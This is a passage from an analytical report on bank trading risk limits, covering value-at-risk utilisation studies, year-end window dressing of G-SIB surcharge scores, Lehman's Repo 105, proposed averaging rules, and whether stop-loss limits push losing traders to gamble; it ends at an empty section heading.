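Li and colleagues measured the net position (what the desk owned minus what it had sold short) and the gross position (the sum of the two). For net securities positions over one week, β was −0.058. They describe this as a 5.8% reduction when utilisation doubles. But because both sides of the equation are logarithms, doubling utilisation multiplies the position by 2^(−0.058), a fall of 3.9%. The table converts their main estimates in the same way.

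| Position | Fall after one day | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net, securities only | 2.1% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Net, including derivatives | 3.1% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| Gross, securities only | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Net positions fell more than gross positions, which is what we would expect if traders were responding to VaR, because a hedged pair of positions adds to the gross total but adds little to VaR. But the adjustment is small. If utilisation doubles from 45% to 90% and VaR then shrinks in proportion to the net securities position, utilisation is still about 86% a week later.

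Some of this decline would probably occur even without a limit. A market maker that has just bought a large block of bonds from a client has high utilisation that day and will usually sell the bonds over the following days. This is consistent with one of the study's tests, in which most of the effect came from days when utilisation was in the top quarter of the desk's own range over the past year. For many desks, that would be far below 100%.

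The study used limit changes at the same bank's other desks to separate the effect of the limit from normal changes in inventories. When a bank lowers limits across its trading business, a Treasury desk's utilisation rises even if its traders have bought nothing. By this estimate, a doubling of utilisation reduced net securities positions by about 16% over a week. The method's weakness is that a bank cutting limits everywhere may also tell its Treasury traders directly to sell.

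Comparing desks within the same bank on the same day removes the effect of such bank-wide orders, though only about a third of the desks had another desk to compare with. The one-week estimate was almost the same as the original but was significant only at the 10% level. Together, the tests make it likely that limits restrain these desks, though how much is uncertain. The traders reduced risk as they approached the VaR limit, whereas the usual worry is that traders near a stop-loss limit will gamble.

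Traders may have good reason to stay well below their limits. Li and colleagues report informal conversations with compliance staff at large banks, which suggest that banks impose substantial fines for breaches.

### The buffer in March 2020

A buffer of 75% of the limit is much larger than ordinary market movements require. If a desk's VaR moved by about 5% on a typical day, the desk could run at 90% utilisation and breach its limit on only 1 day in 100. Running at 25% makes sense mainly as protection against a crisis, unless managers have set the limit so high that it hardly constrains the desk.

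Evidence from March 2020 suggests that at least Treasury desks keep unused room under their limits as protection against a crisis. Their average utilisation approached 100%, about three times its normal level, even though banks were raising limits at the time. A desk that had entered the crisis at 50% would have reached 150% if its utilisation had also tripled. On 13 March, utilisation ranged from 15% to 108%.

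The 108% figure is evidence against gaming at that desk, since a trader managing the number to avoid a breach would have kept it below 100%. Other desks may have found ways to stay under. Researchers can observe that dealers closer to their limits sold more Treasuries to the Federal Reserve in its emergency purchases, accepted slightly lower prices for them, and bought less from clients. These were real reductions in risk, which dealers would not have needed to make if they had only trimmed their VaR estimates.

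Banks loosened limits in the March 2020 crisis, but only partly. On an average day that month, a Treasury desk had a 3% chance of getting a higher limit, ten times the usual rate. In *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making*, Anderson, McArthur and Wang (2022) found a similar pattern at corporate bond desks between 2017 and 2020. Limits came closer to binding in March 2020, and banks eased them by less than risk had increased. If banks raised limits whenever desks asked, utilisation should not have risen so much.

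### Currency desks and rising limits

The best evidence that limits are flexible comes from currency trading. *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns* (Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 currency desks at 11 banks, mainly from 2016 to 2022. It found 1,071 limit changes, on roughly 1% of desk-days. Higher utilisation over the previous 20 trading days predicted an increase in the limit, and the estimate was almost four times its standard error.

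We would expect that pattern if managers gave in to desks that were running out of room. But Barbiero and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, which is that traders use more of their limits when they expect good returns, and the bank may raise the limits to earn more. A manager who approves an increase may be making a sound business decision or removing a useful restraint, and the statistical pattern is the same in both cases. The reason recorded for each increase and the desk's later losses would be better evidence of which it was.

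The study's main purpose was to measure how limits affect currency markets. The researchers first removed the part of each limit change shared by the bank's desks and the part predictable from past limits and utilisation. They treated the remainder as a shock unrelated to market conditions, gave more weight to banks with large exposures in a currency, and compared currencies quarter by quarter.

When limits tightened by one standard deviation, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 6%. Tighter limits also made currency movements larger. A typical shift in demand towards dollars lowered a foreign currency by about 1%, and a simultaneous tightening of limits lowered it by a further 0.33%. When both happened, US banks also reduced their net holdings of the currency by about 5% of a standard deviation. The effect on exchange rates disappeared after about three months.

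These results suggest that limits influence traders well before a breach, which fits caution better than gaming. Even a desk at 30% of its limit may be constrained, because its traders could be holding back to leave room for the next large client order.

### Peaks within the month and the day

A desk can come close to its limit for a day without much effect on its monthly figures. If it uses 25% of its limit on 20 trading days and 99% on one, its median is 25% and its average is 28.5%. Testing for bunching therefore requires daily data. High utilisation was uncommon at those 18 desks in the daily Treasury data, but the other types of desk could have had short peaks that don't appear in their monthly figures.

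Daily figures have a similar gap because banks report utilisation at the end of the day. A trader could hold twice the permitted risk at noon and sell most of it before the close. This would resemble, on a smaller scale, a bank shrinking its balance sheet at year-end to lower its G-SIB score, which measures its global systemic importance and sets its additional capital requirement. Bräuning and colleagues found that desks earned most of their income from positions opened the same day, so the unreported hours matter. But much of that income came from commissions and the margin between buying and selling prices, which a desk can earn without ever holding a large position.

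### Limits other than VaR

Most desks are subject to several limits at once, so a desk at 25% of its VaR limit may be at 98% of another. Of the 18 Treasury desks, 11 also had a limit on DV01, the change in the value of their positions when interest rates move by a hundredth of a percentage point. Of the 167 currency desks, 120 had a limit on delta, their net exposure to exchange rates after converting options into equivalent amounts of currency.

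The utilisation figures above cover only VaR limits, so they don't show whether desks bunch under position, notional or intraday limits. If traders want to use all of a limit, bunching is probably more likely under these other limits, because traders can control their positions more precisely than their VaR. A bond trader can work out how much each purchase adds to DV01 and stop at 99% of the limit, but new market data can change the same trader's VaR overnight.

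Li and colleagues found that Treasury traders cut net positions as utilisation of their DV01 limits rose, but responded two to five times as strongly to VaR utilisation. VaR seems to be the more important limit for these desks. This may not be true of desks that trade options or illiquid bonds, where VaR often captures less of the risk.

### Market makers under supervision

Bräuning and colleagues included only desks whose main business was market making. A market maker earns most of its income by serving clients, so it has less to gain from filling its risk limit than a trader who is paid for betting on prices. JPMorgan's London Whale portfolio was not in the sample because it belonged to an investment office and because it collapsed before the data begin.

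The banks also knew that supervisors would see the figures. Regulations require banks to justify any increase in a desk's limit, have the justification independently reviewed, and keep records of breaches. The chief executive must confirm every year that the bank has processes to ensure the data are accurate.

This kind of reporting can change behaviour by itself. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) examined weekly trading profits at 13 US banks from 2013 to mid-2017. Profits rose and fell with the stock market before the Volcker rule took effect, but not afterwards. Banks had to start reporting at different times over two and a half years, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those that had not. Reporting accounted for between half and two-thirds of the reduction in stock-market risk.

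Falato and colleagues also found that banks' exposure to the dollar increased once they had to report, which they consider consistent with banks moving into trades that the rule exempted. The low utilisation since 2016 therefore comes from desks that were being monitored and had already adjusted to it. How these desks would have used their limits without daily reporting is unknown, and they could have taken more risk that the monitored measures did not capture.

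### Utilisation calculated with the bank's own VaR

Banks calculate utilisation with their own VaR models, so a bank that understates VaR also understates utilisation. Li and colleagues point out that managers set the limit with the same model. If the model always gives a figure 20% too low, managers who are used to this may set a lower limit, and utilisation will still be meaningful. The greater danger is a change in the model after managers have set the limit, like the one that halved measured VaR at JPMorgan's investment office.

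Understatement of a plausible size cannot explain the low median. If VaR is a fifth too low, a desk that reports 25% is really using 31% of its limit. A desk at its limit would report 25% only if its VaR were 75% too low, and with normally distributed profits its losses would then exceed VaR on 28% of days, which would be obvious in a backtest. The same errors matter much more near the limit, where a desk that reports 85% with a VaR one-fifth too low is really using 106%.

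Li and colleagues also compared reported VaR with a separate estimate based on each desk's past profits and losses and on market volatility, and found a correlation of 0.55. The estimate and a constant for each desk together explained 72% of the variation in reported VaR, but much of that may reflect lasting differences in size between desks. The comparison does not test whether reported VaR becomes too low as a desk approaches its limit, although the supervisory data include the daily profits and limits needed for that test.

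Neither that test nor a search for bunching would find positions whose losses are too rare to affect VaR. About a tenth of the desks that Bräuning and colleagues studied typically used less than 2.3% of their VaR limits. Most of them may have traded little, but a desk with large risks that VaR leaves out could have equally low utilisation.

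## Balance sheets trimmed for the reporting date

US trading desks report their risk every day, but many other requirements depend on a bank's balance sheet on a single day known in advance. A bank can shrink its balance sheet for that day and grow it again afterwards, which is called window dressing. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on value-at-risk (VaR). The world's largest banks hold fewer derivatives at the end of the year than in the months on either side, and they cut most when a small reduction would lower their capital requirement.

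A window-dressed figure is accurate on the reporting date but unrepresentative of the rest of the period. If a bank lends €100 billion in short-term markets on most days but €75 billion on 31 December, it reports €75 billion, and an auditor will find nothing wrong.

In 1992, Allen and Saunders distinguished active window dressing, in which a bank chooses to shrink its balance sheet, from passive window dressing, in which outside forces shrink it. For example, a company that wants to show little debt in its own accounts may repay a loan just before the quarter ends, which shrinks its bank's balance sheet whether or not the bank wants it to. Only active window dressing is strategic, and most of the argument over the evidence is about how to tell the two apart.

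### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often within days, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan secured by the securities, and accountants normally treat it as one, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet with a matching debt.

Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, used a type of repurchase agreement called Repo 105, in which it handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received. Lehman held that the extra margin allowed it to record the transaction as a sale, which removed the securities from its balance sheet. It used the cash to repay other debts, then borrowed again a few days into the new quarter to buy the securities back.

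Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that these trades had removed $38.6 billion from the balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and $50.4 billion at the end of the second. Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity at the end of that second quarter. The ratio would have been 13.9 if the securities had been included.

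Lehman's Repo 105 transactions count as window dressing because of their timing, but they were closer to misreporting than to an ordinary year-end cut, even if the accounting was permissible. A bank that lets its repos lapse for the last days of December actually has a smaller balance sheet on the 31st. Lehman's balance sheet was smaller only under its reading of an accounting rule, since it was still committed to buying the securities back, and it did not tell investors about the practice.

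### What a lower score is worth

The clearest incentive to window-dress today comes from the additional capital that regulators require of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), those whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. Each year the Basel Committee gives about 75 of the largest banks a G-SIB score. It combines 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. Each indicator measures the bank's share of the total for the whole sample:

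score in basis points = sum of [weight × (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000]

A few indicators, such as payments, are totals for the year. The others, which make up about 87% of the weight, are balances at the end of the bank's financial year. The bank's score determines its bucket.

| Score | Additional capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets |
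|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | $10 billion |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | $15 billion |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | $20 billion |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | $25 billion |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | $35 billion |

Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets expects a score of 234. It has €40 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts agreed privately instead of on an exchange, out of €618 trillion for the whole sample. These are notional amounts, or face values. Notional derivatives have a weight of one-fifteenth, so they contribute

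(40 ÷ 618) × 10,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 43 basis points

If the bank cuts its derivatives by €6 trillion for the year-end, the contribution becomes

(34 ÷ 612) × 10,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 37 basis points

The bank's score falls to 228, which puts it in the lowest bucket and reduces its required capital by $5 billion. If equity costs the bank 5 percentage points more than debt, it saves about $250 million a year.

A bank can reduce its notional derivatives total at year-end without giving up much business. If it pays a fixed interest rate on €1 billion under one contract and receives the same rate on the same amount under another, it can cancel both, which lowers the total by €2 billion and leaves its exposure to interest rates unchanged. Dealers do this routinely and call it compression. So a year-end fall in derivatives doesn't necessarily mean the bank was safer even on the reporting date.

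The score measures each bank's share of the total, so a bank that trims its balance sheet lowers its own score and raises the others'. If all the banks in the sample cut their derivatives by 15%, no bank's score would change. Banks that mainly lend to households can't shrink their balance sheets just for a few days, so they look more important than they are.

US banks also calculate a second score, known as method 2, and must meet whichever requirement is higher. Method 2 multiplies most of a bank's own amounts by fixed coefficients. The Federal Reserve adopted them in 2015, partly so that a bank could predict how its actions would affect its surcharge, which also helps a bank aim for a threshold. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), notes that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end.

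This is the bunching that the published figures on VaR limits don't show. A bank can control its notional derivatives far more precisely than its VaR, so it makes sense to find bunching here. But only eight US banks are subject to the surcharge, too few for a convincing statistical test.

### Whether the surcharge causes the year-end fall

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, in research first published in 2021, estimated the scores of banks in the European Union (EU) using figures from the quarter-ends on either side of the year-end. They found that the scores of G-SIBs would have been materially higher. Between 2014 and 2020, lower year-end scores reduced the capital requirements of up to 13 banks, three of which avoided G-SIB status altogether.

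This shows that year-end data are unrepresentative, but not that the surcharge is the reason. Trading slows over Christmas, and bank levies, stress tests and annual accounts also use year-end data. Garcia and colleagues therefore compared G-SIBs with other banks in the EU, and Berry, Khan and Rezende did so in the United States. Both teams found that G-SIBs cut back more at year-end than other banks did, and that the gap widened after the surcharge took effect in 2016.

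However, G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways. They trade more, they have different customers, and other rules that apply to them changed at about the same time.

A better comparison is between banks close to a threshold and banks far from one. A bank just below a threshold could lose $5 billion of capital relief by growing slightly, while a bank in the middle of a bucket gains nothing from a small cut. Customers have no reason to treat the two banks differently. Behn and co-authors (2022) and Garcia and colleagues found larger year-end cuts at European G-SIBs that were close to a threshold, but both studies covered few banks and few years.

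### Seventy banks before and after 2016

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) is the most thorough test. It uses confidential quarterly data from 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2022, covering about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. After 2016, banks' derivatives were on average 9% lower at year-end than at the adjacent quarter-ends. The fall was larger in groups of banks with a stronger incentive to window-dress.

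| Banks | Number | Average year-end fall since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 9% |
| With relatively large trading books | 36 | 14% |
| Of these, banks whose G-SIB surcharge is at least as high as their domestic one | 17 | 18% |
| Of these, banks usually just below a threshold | 10 | 22% |

The third row matters because some banks face a higher surcharge for their importance at home than for their global importance. Only the higher surcharge applies, so lowering their G-SIB score would not reduce it.

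To isolate the effect of the framework, the researchers split the 70 banks into 15 that were usually within 40 basis points below a threshold and 55 that were above one or further away. Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the 55 banks kept making cuts of about that size, while the average cut among the 15 rose to more than 20% in 2019 and was still nearly 15% in 2020 and 2021. The 5% cut common to both groups roughly measures the effect of the Christmas lull and of year-end incentives other than the framework.

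The main estimate allows for each bank's size, capital, type of business and country. Banks just below a threshold increased their year-end cuts by 8 percentage points more than the others did. Those banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, so the effect is

8% × €351 trillion ≈ €28 trillion

Naylor and colleagues round this to €30 trillion, or about 5% of the world total, and attribute roughly half of the year-end contraction to the framework. In a later summary, Naylor, Corrias and Welz put the effect at 3% to 5% of the world total and "nearly half" of the contraction. They also rule out that the business moved to other banks for a few days, because the other banks' year-end falls did not get smaller.

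The direction of the effect is much more certain than the euro amount. If the standard error of 3 percentage points is correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about €7 trillion to €49 trillion. The calculation also applies an average that weights every bank equally to a total dominated by a few very large dealers. However, the estimate rises to 11 percentage points among banks with more than €800 billion of assets, which suggests that small banks do not account for the result.

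There is also a problem with the published formula for the year-end fall:

[(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [½ × (Q3 + Q1)]

Here Q3, Q4 and Q1 are the bank's derivatives at three successive quarter-ends. A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 has cut its derivatives by 10%, but this formula gives 20%. If the researchers calculated it that way, all their percentages are twice the true fall, and the effect of the framework is about €14 trillion. The formula is probably a misprint, because elsewhere they describe a value of −100% as a bank that more than doubled its derivatives, which fits averaging the two gaps instead of adding them.

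The researchers grouped banks by year-end scores, which trimming reduces, so a bank may be "just below" a threshold because it trimmed. But a bank that shrinks for unrelated reasons should land just above a threshold as often as just below one. Banks that trim heavily tend to end up just below, which is hard to explain unless they were aiming for it. The researchers chose the 40-point range after looking at the data, though other ranges gave similar results.

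The gap between the groups was statistically significant in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but not in 2020 or 2021, when it was about 5 percentage points. Naylor and colleagues suggest that fewer of the 15 banks were near a threshold by then. If so, keeping the groups fixed for the whole period would understate the effect in the later years.

### Quarter-end repos and the leverage ratio

Repos allow a different kind of comparison because some countries' regulators measure the leverage ratio on a single day, while others use an average. The ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, regardless of their risk. Repo lending is very safe and earns little, but it counts in full, so it is the obvious exposure to cut.

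A bank with €40 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures has a leverage ratio of 4%. If it lets €50 billion of repos lapse for the last four trading days of the quarter, its ratio on the final day rises to 4.2%, but its average ratio over all 63 trading days rises only to 4.01%.

EU banks could calculate the ratio from their quarter-end positions, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to average daily figures. Aldasoro and co-authors (2022) found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere, and that this affected prices. A seasonal fall in demand ought to affect both groups, so it could explain the difference only if demand from EU banks' customers fell more than demand from other banks' customers at each quarter-end.

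Bassi and co-authors (2023) estimate that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% in the few days before a quarter-end, and by 25% before the year-end. Munyan (2017) found that non-US banks took an average of $170 billion out of the US repo market at quarter-ends. Money market funds and other repo lenders then have to put their cash elsewhere.

The year-end fall is twice the usual quarter-end fall, which might reflect the G-SIB score, the holidays or both. Bassi and co-authors used daily data on individual trades to try to separate these explanations. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold reduced the repos that appeared on their balance sheets but maintained those that did not. G-SIBs further from a threshold maintained both. A holiday drop in customer demand would probably have affected both kinds of repo similarly. The test's main weakness is its sample of only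 six banks, three in each group.

Naylor and colleagues estimated that banks just below a threshold increased their year-end repo cuts by 13 percentage points relative to other banks. This estimate was larger than the one for derivatives but significant only at the 10% level, and they treat it with caution. Banks can cut and rebuild repos so quickly that they may trim them even when no threshold is near, and quarterly data cannot capture changes that last a few days.

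### The banks' objection

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight US banks subject to the surcharge, argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 show no clear case of window dressing. Its members would have to report more data, and possibly hold more capital, if regulators disagreed, so the claim should be checked but not dismissed.

Eight banks and six year-ends give only 48 observations, so even a substantial effect could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The period also includes 2020 and 2021, when Naylor and colleagues found a smaller gap. The Forum may largely be right about repos, because US leverage rules already use averages and the year-end dips in Naylor and colleagues' data are most striking in the euro area.

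Other explanations are less convincing for derivatives. US banks' derivatives totals fall sharply at year-end in the same data, and Berry and colleagues found that US G-SIBs cut theirs more than other US banks did. The Federal Reserve, which sees every bank's reports, also found the clustering near the tops of score bands. Together, these findings make it likely that some US banks have trimmed their derivatives to lower the surcharge, but they don't show which ones did or that all eight did.

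Seasonality is a more serious objection than anything specific to the United States. Customers trade less in late December, companies tidy up their accounts, and dealers run compression before the year closes. Naylor and colleagues' results are consistent with these seasonal effects, since about half of the contraction is not due to the framework. Canadian and Japanese banks could help separate the causes, because their financial years end in October and March respectively, rather than December. They are in the sample, but the main estimates don't show them separately.

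### Averaging and what it costs

If the score used an average over the whole year, a brief cut would barely affect it. The bank in the earlier example gained 6 basis points by removing €6 trillion of derivatives for the year-end. If it removed them for four trading days out of 250, daily averaging would reduce the gain to about 0.1 basis points. With an average of month-end figures, a cut in December alone would gain 0.5 basis points, and the bank would have to repeat it at all twelve month-ends to gain the full 6. The bank could still lower its score by staying smaller all year, but that would really make it less important to the financial system.

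The Basel Committee proposed averaging in a March 2024 consultation. According to Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the committee asked about daily, month-end and quarter-end data and preferred daily data.

The Federal Reserve's proposal would have US G-SIBs average daily values for derivatives, tradable securities, and claims on and debts to other financial firms. These are mostly positions that a bank can change quickly and already tracks every day. The proposal would require only monthly values for cross-border claims, which can require staff to trace guarantors and collateral by hand, and for assets with no observable market price, which a bank can't easily shed for just a few days.

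In a joint letter, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, SIFMA and other trade groups ask for derivatives to be averaged monthly rather than daily. They argue that contracts build up between rounds of compression, so daily figures would overstate the notional amount. They have a point, since contracts awaiting compression add little net risk. But if banks timed compression for just before each month-end, monthly data would record only the low points.

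Averaging would cost banks more than the added reporting, because a bank that can no longer shrink for the year-end must either hold more capital or do less business throughout the year. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* says that averaging could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce the balance sheet capacity that banks offer. Customers would be worse off without that capacity, although some of it exists now only because the score doesn't count it.

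The Federal Reserve would also narrow the method 2 bands from 100 basis points to 20, and each step between bands would change the capital requirement by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then save $1 billion of capital by dropping below a threshold, not $5 billion, but there would be five times as many thresholds. If the bank's position within its band is random, cutting its score by 6 basis points has a 6% chance of crossing a threshold now and would have a 30% chance under the new bands. The expected saving is $300 million in both cases. Narrower bands would therefore spread the incentive more evenly among banks, while averaging would reduce it.

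Banks that are not yet G-SIBs would have an easier rule. The larger ones would average four quarter-end figures, because the Federal Reserve thinks they have less incentive to manage their scores and less capacity to report daily data. The weaker incentive is doubtful for a bank just under 130 points, because the surcharge jumps from nothing to 1% at that threshold. Such a bank would need to trim its balance sheet four times a year instead of once.

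### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The Basel Committee has been slow to move from consultation to a new standard. It approved the "end-2024 assessment exercise" in October 2025 (Basel Committee, 2025), and the Federal Reserve's notice of March 2026 still refers to the averaging options as a consultation. The EU has its own regulation containing the Basel scoring method, so EU banks' scores will change only when the EU amends that regulation.

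The United States is closer to a decision. The Federal Reserve withdrew its 2023 proposal when it issued the current one, and it took comments until 18 June 2026. The rules were still pending on 17 November, according to Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalise the surcharge framework shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that bankers and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the text.

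Averaging is one of the few parts of the US package that would tend to raise the surcharge. The Federal Reserve would also divide most method 2 coefficients by 1.2, lowering the corresponding parts of the score by a sixth, and then adjust the coefficients every year for economic growth. Schroeder (2026) reported in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* that the proposals, together with changes to other capital rules, would reduce large banks' capital by 4.8%. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the surcharge changes and estimated that they would save the G-SIBs about $60 billion of capital.

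## Whether stop-loss limits push losing traders to gamble

A stop-loss limit is a limit on a trader's losses over a period such as a day, month or year. It protects the bank from traders who keep waiting for a recovery, and it forces managers to look at positions that have gone wrong. But it can also give traders who are close to the limit a reason to gamble, because they may have little left to lose personally and a single large win may be their only remaining chance of a bonus.

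The argument that stop-loss limits push losing traders to gamble holds under fairly specific conditions. Most studies of people trading after losses find that they take modestly more risk, but some professionals take less, and the studies don't cover bank desks near a formal stop-loss limit.

### A trader $2 million from the limit

Suppose a trader has lost $8 million this year against a stop-loss limit of $10 million. The bank pays the trader 10% of any profit for the year and nothing if the year ends in a loss. A bet that wins or loses $1 million would leave the trader down $7 million or $9 million, so it cannot produce a bonus. Another bet wins $12 million with probability 40% and loses $12 million otherwise:

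average result for the bank: 0.4 × $12 million − 0.6 × $12 million = −$2.4 million

trader's expected bonus: 0.4 × 10% × ($12 million − $8 million) = $160,000

The bank should refuse this bet, while a trader who cares only about this year's bonus will take it.

If the bet fails, the trader ends the year down $20 million, twice the limit. This can happen only if losses jump past the stop. A market may open far below the previous day's close, an option may lose most of its value on an announcement, or a position may be too large to sell quickly. If the price moved smoothly and the bank closed the position as soon as the total loss reached $10 million, the same bet would have only about a 12% chance of success. The trader would still want to bet, but the expected bonus would fall to $46,000 and the bank's average loss would fall sharply, to about $400,000.

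The bonus alone would tempt a losing trader to gamble. A nearby limit adds to the temptation because it makes a slow recovery unlikely. A trader who makes a series of fair $1 million bets from −$8 million has a 1 in 7 chance of reaching +$4 million before hitting the limit at −$10 million. The single large bet has a 40% chance. If the limit were $20 million, the small bets would succeed half the time, and the trader would prefer them. But reaching either the target or the limit would take 144 bets on average, so a trader with only a few weeks left in the year might still choose the large bet.

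### What keeping the job is worth

A trader who breaches the limit may also lose the job. Let J be what the job is worth to the trader, including future bonuses, and suppose that a breach always leads to dismissal. If the trader could stop now and be sure of staying, the large bet would put J at risk with probability 60%. The trader should then refuse it if

0.6 × J > $160,000

which is true when the job is worth more than about $267,000. For many traders at large banks it probably is.

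But a trader who has lost $8 million may expect to be fired anyway. If the chance of being fired without the bet is q, and winning the bet makes the job safe, the trader gambles when $160,000 exceeds (0.6 − q) × J.

| Chance of dismissal if the trader stops at −$8 million | The trader gambles if the job is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | $267,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 |
| 40% | $800,000 |
| 50% | $1.6 million |
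| 60% or more | any amount |

A valuable job discourages a trader who feels secure from gambling. This effect soon disappears once dismissal is more likely than not, and when the chance of dismissal is above 60%, a valuable job gives the trader more reason to gamble. Managers who dismiss traders for large losses within the limit can therefore encourage the gambling they want to prevent.

### Three motives that look alike

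The trader in the example gambles because limited liability leaves the bank with most of the loss. A trader who felt nothing about losing money would make the same choice. Armstrong and Brigo's S-shaped utility curve adds psychology to this calculation.

People often call that psychology loss aversion, which is slightly misleading. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, which by itself makes people avoid risk. The gambling comes from another part of the theory, diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. *Do Losses Linger?* (Garvey, Murphy and Wu, 2005) gives the example of an investor who can sell a share at a loss of $10,000 or keep it, with equal chances of losing $20,000 and breaking even. If pain grows with the square root of the loss, selling causes 100 units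 of pain and keeping the share causes 71 on average. Loss aversion multiplies both figures by 2.25, so keeping the share still hurts less.

The wish to break even is a narrower motive. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people who had lost money were attracted to bets that could recover their losses. The next table shows where the three motives lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | Limited liability | Diminishing sensitivity | Wish to break even |
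|---|---|---|---|
| The trader pays all losses personally | Gambling stops | Gambling continues | Gambling continues |
| No available bet could recover the whole loss | Little reason to gamble | Gambling continues | Gambling stops |
| The trader has just returned to zero | Gambling continues, since further losses are the bank's | The trader becomes cautious | The trader becomes cautious |

Traders may also take more risk after a loss for other reasons. A trader may believe that a falling asset has become a better purchase. *Irrational risk‑taking of professionals?* (Berlinger, Dömötör and Szűcs, 2021) cites work showing that a fund manager can improve the Sharpe ratio, a standard performance measure, by taking more risk after bad results. Researchers who see only that risk rises after losses can't tell which reason applies. They also need to know who paid for the losses and whether the extra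 trades made money.

### Traders who paid for their own losses

The best-known evidence comes from Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway, who studied traders dealing in Treasury bond futures for their own accounts on the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade in 1998. A digest by the CFA Institute (2005) reports that traders with morning losses made more and larger trades in the afternoon and built up bigger positions. According to Berlinger and colleagues, a morning loss made a trader 16% more likely to take above-average risk that afternoon. If a trader with a morning gain took such risk on 50 afternoons out of 100, one with a morning loss would take it on 58. The effect was gone by the next day.

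Garvey and colleagues found much the same among 150 stock traders at an American securities dealer between June 2002 and May 2003. The firm barred them from holding positions overnight, and they held positions for 13 minutes on average. They paid all of their net losses and typically kept 70% to 80% of their net profits. After a morning loss, they made more and larger trades than usual in the afternoon and let prices move further before closing a position. They took the most afternoon risk after the worst mornings. After morning gains, the size of the gain made no obvious difference to how much risk they took in the afternoon.

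The average effect was small, between 0.045 and 0.074 standard deviations on the four measures of risk. If those measures were roughly normally distributed, losing traders were about 10% to 16% more likely than winning ones to take above-average afternoon risk, close to the Chicago figure.

Garvey and colleagues also compared traders with each other on the same day, which removes the effect of market-wide shocks, such as a busy market that causes both morning losses and heavy afternoon trading. News about a single stock could still cause both. Traders' sincere belief in their trades is a weaker explanation, because those who responded most to morning losses performed far worse overall.

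In both studies, traders bore their own losses, so limited liability cannot be the main cause. Diminishing sensitivity and the wish to break even both remain possible causes. The effect faded overnight, which suggests that traders judged themselves by the day. Bank traders whose bonuses depend on annual results have a different deadline, and they may respond more strongly than either study shows because they are risking the bank's money.

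### Customers who moved their own limits

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) examines the actual loss limits set by 187,521 customers of an online brokerage from June 2013 to August 2015. Most of their trades were leveraged bets on currencies. The brokerage required customers to set a loss limit and a gain limit when opening a position, but they could change either one until the price reached it.

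The largest group of customers, 46%, most often set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, so they planned to give up early on losing trades, but many then held on to them. When a position was losing money, the most common response was to move the loss limit further away. Customers tended to sell winning positions before they reached the gain limit. With borrowing included, the gain limit on the median position started 3.9 percentage points wider than the loss limit. By the time customers closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.5 points wider than the gain limit.

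These customers were risking their own money, so their behaviour again suggests a psychological cause rather than limited liability. But they were amateurs who could move a limit with a click, whereas a bank trader has to persuade a manager. An automatic stop would have closed the customers' positions for them.

Heimer and colleagues compared binding limits with ones that could be overridden, in experiments with small, fair bets. More participants agreed to start betting when they could set limits that they were unable to change later than when they had no such commitment. Just as many started when they could override their limits, but most of them then departed from their plans. A flexible stop-loss limit may therefore do harm even before losses approach it, by making a risky position look safer than it is.

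In earlier experiments, Alex Imas, one of the same researchers, found that people took more risk while a loss existed only on paper, but less once they had realised it. A stop-loss limit that closes the position realises the loss, so enforcing it might make the trader more careful afterwards. If so, any gambling should occur mainly before the trader reaches the limit, or when managers let the trader continue past it.

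### Professionals who took less risk after losses

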